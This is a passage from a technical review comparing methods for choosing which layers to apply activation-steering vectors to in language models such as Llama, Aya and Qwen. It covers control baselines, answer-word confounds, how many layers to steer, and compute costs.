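W2S-Multi achieved 93 per cent of the best possible gain in Llama and 66 per cent in Aya. The control did about as well in Llama and better in Aya, though the Aya results are less certain because there were only 8 to 32 such questions per trait. The control also took 155 times as many training runs, because it searched all 4,960 sets. When Nelwan and Wicaksono limited the control to as many runs as W2S-Multi, it still did better in all 12 Aya comparisons but did worse in 8 of the 12 Llama comparisons.

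The success of the control suggests that much of this steering pushes the model towards the word "Yes" or "No". A vector for a trait should not need different layers depending on which word matches the trait. The harm from fixed layers fits this explanation. When Nelwan and Wicaksono steered the five layers with the largest average effects, 249 answers out of 2,400 changed from correct to wrong and only 228 from wrong to correct. In Llama, fixed layers helped when "Yes" matched the trait and hurt when "No" did.

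Steering is unnecessary for a yes-or-no question if a classifier can already predict the matching answer. Open-ended text may have no such answer to predict, so the gains may not carry over to it. Nelwan and Wicaksono also had another language model judge whether the steered models' written explanations endorsed the trait. Steering raised the average score in Llama from 0.475 to 0.640, but choosing layers for each question did not score significantly higher than LayerNavigator, even though it had a ten-point advantage in answer probability.

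One piece of evidence that questions differ in more than the answer is that each question's own best layers worked better than layers taken from another question with the same answer. However, those layers were chosen because they worked best on that question, so they had to beat any other set. Only the size of their advantage can therefore count as evidence.

Gadgil and colleagues report no control of this kind. Their predictor also takes the question as input, so it could have learned which answer letter to favour.

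Nguyen and colleagues tested W2S-Multi alongside TopoSteer. W2S-Multi averaged 81.3 per cent, compared with 78.9 for TopoSteer's main score. In Qwen-7B, where the geometric selectors were almost indistinguishable, the scores were 89.0 and 85.9 per cent. This is more evidence that layer choice matters in that model, although some of the gain may again come from predicting the answer.

### How many layers to steer

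Steering more layers doesn't always help. In Llama-3B, LayerNavigator's average rose from 73.8 per cent with one layer to 81.4 with two, then fell to 75.1 with three. In Qwen-32B, steering three layers for one trait raised perplexity from 3.8 to as much as 16.8. Gadgil and colleagues found that two layers worked best with CAA vectors on multiple-choice questions, but one layer was better when they predicted a separate vector for each question.

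Nelwan and Wicaksono choose the number of layers separately for each question. Their method adds layers in ranked order and keeps the number that gives the predicted answer the highest probability. It used an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya, and preserved nearly all of the gain from always using three. It also reduced damage to the text, but almost entirely for one trait in Llama. That trait accounted for 915 of the 942 severe failures they recorded.

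Part of the damage from steering several layers comes from the steering adding up across them. Steering four fixed layers in Llama lowered the average probability of the matching answer by 4.0 points and raised perplexity by 143. When the multiplier was divided by the square root of the number of layers, the probability instead rose by 10.1 points and perplexity rose by only 3.2. Comparisons between different numbers of layers at a fixed multiplier therefore partly reflect differences in total steering strength.

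Searching every combination may be unnecessary. For each question, Nelwan and Wicaksono compared the three layers that worked best individually with the best of all 4,960 sets of three. Over all test questions, the difference was never more than about 2.6 points and was usually less than one. The useful layers lie close together in the middle of the network, and their vectors are similar, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya. One layer can therefore often replace another.

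The same shortcut works reasonably well for choosing a fixed set of layers. On the questions in the table above, the three layers with the best average individual effects came within about two points of the best fixed set in both models, with both sets chosen in hindsight. An ordinary layer sweep would find such layers with 32 tests.

For short answers, a geometric selector saves little time over testing every layer. Nguyen and colleagues found that evaluating all six traits took an average of 8.4 minutes per model with TopoSteer and 15.9 with W2S-Multi, which tests every layer. The saving would be larger for open-ended behaviours, where each test requires generating and grading a long answer, but the comparison of TopoSteer with LayerNavigator used only yes-or-no questions.
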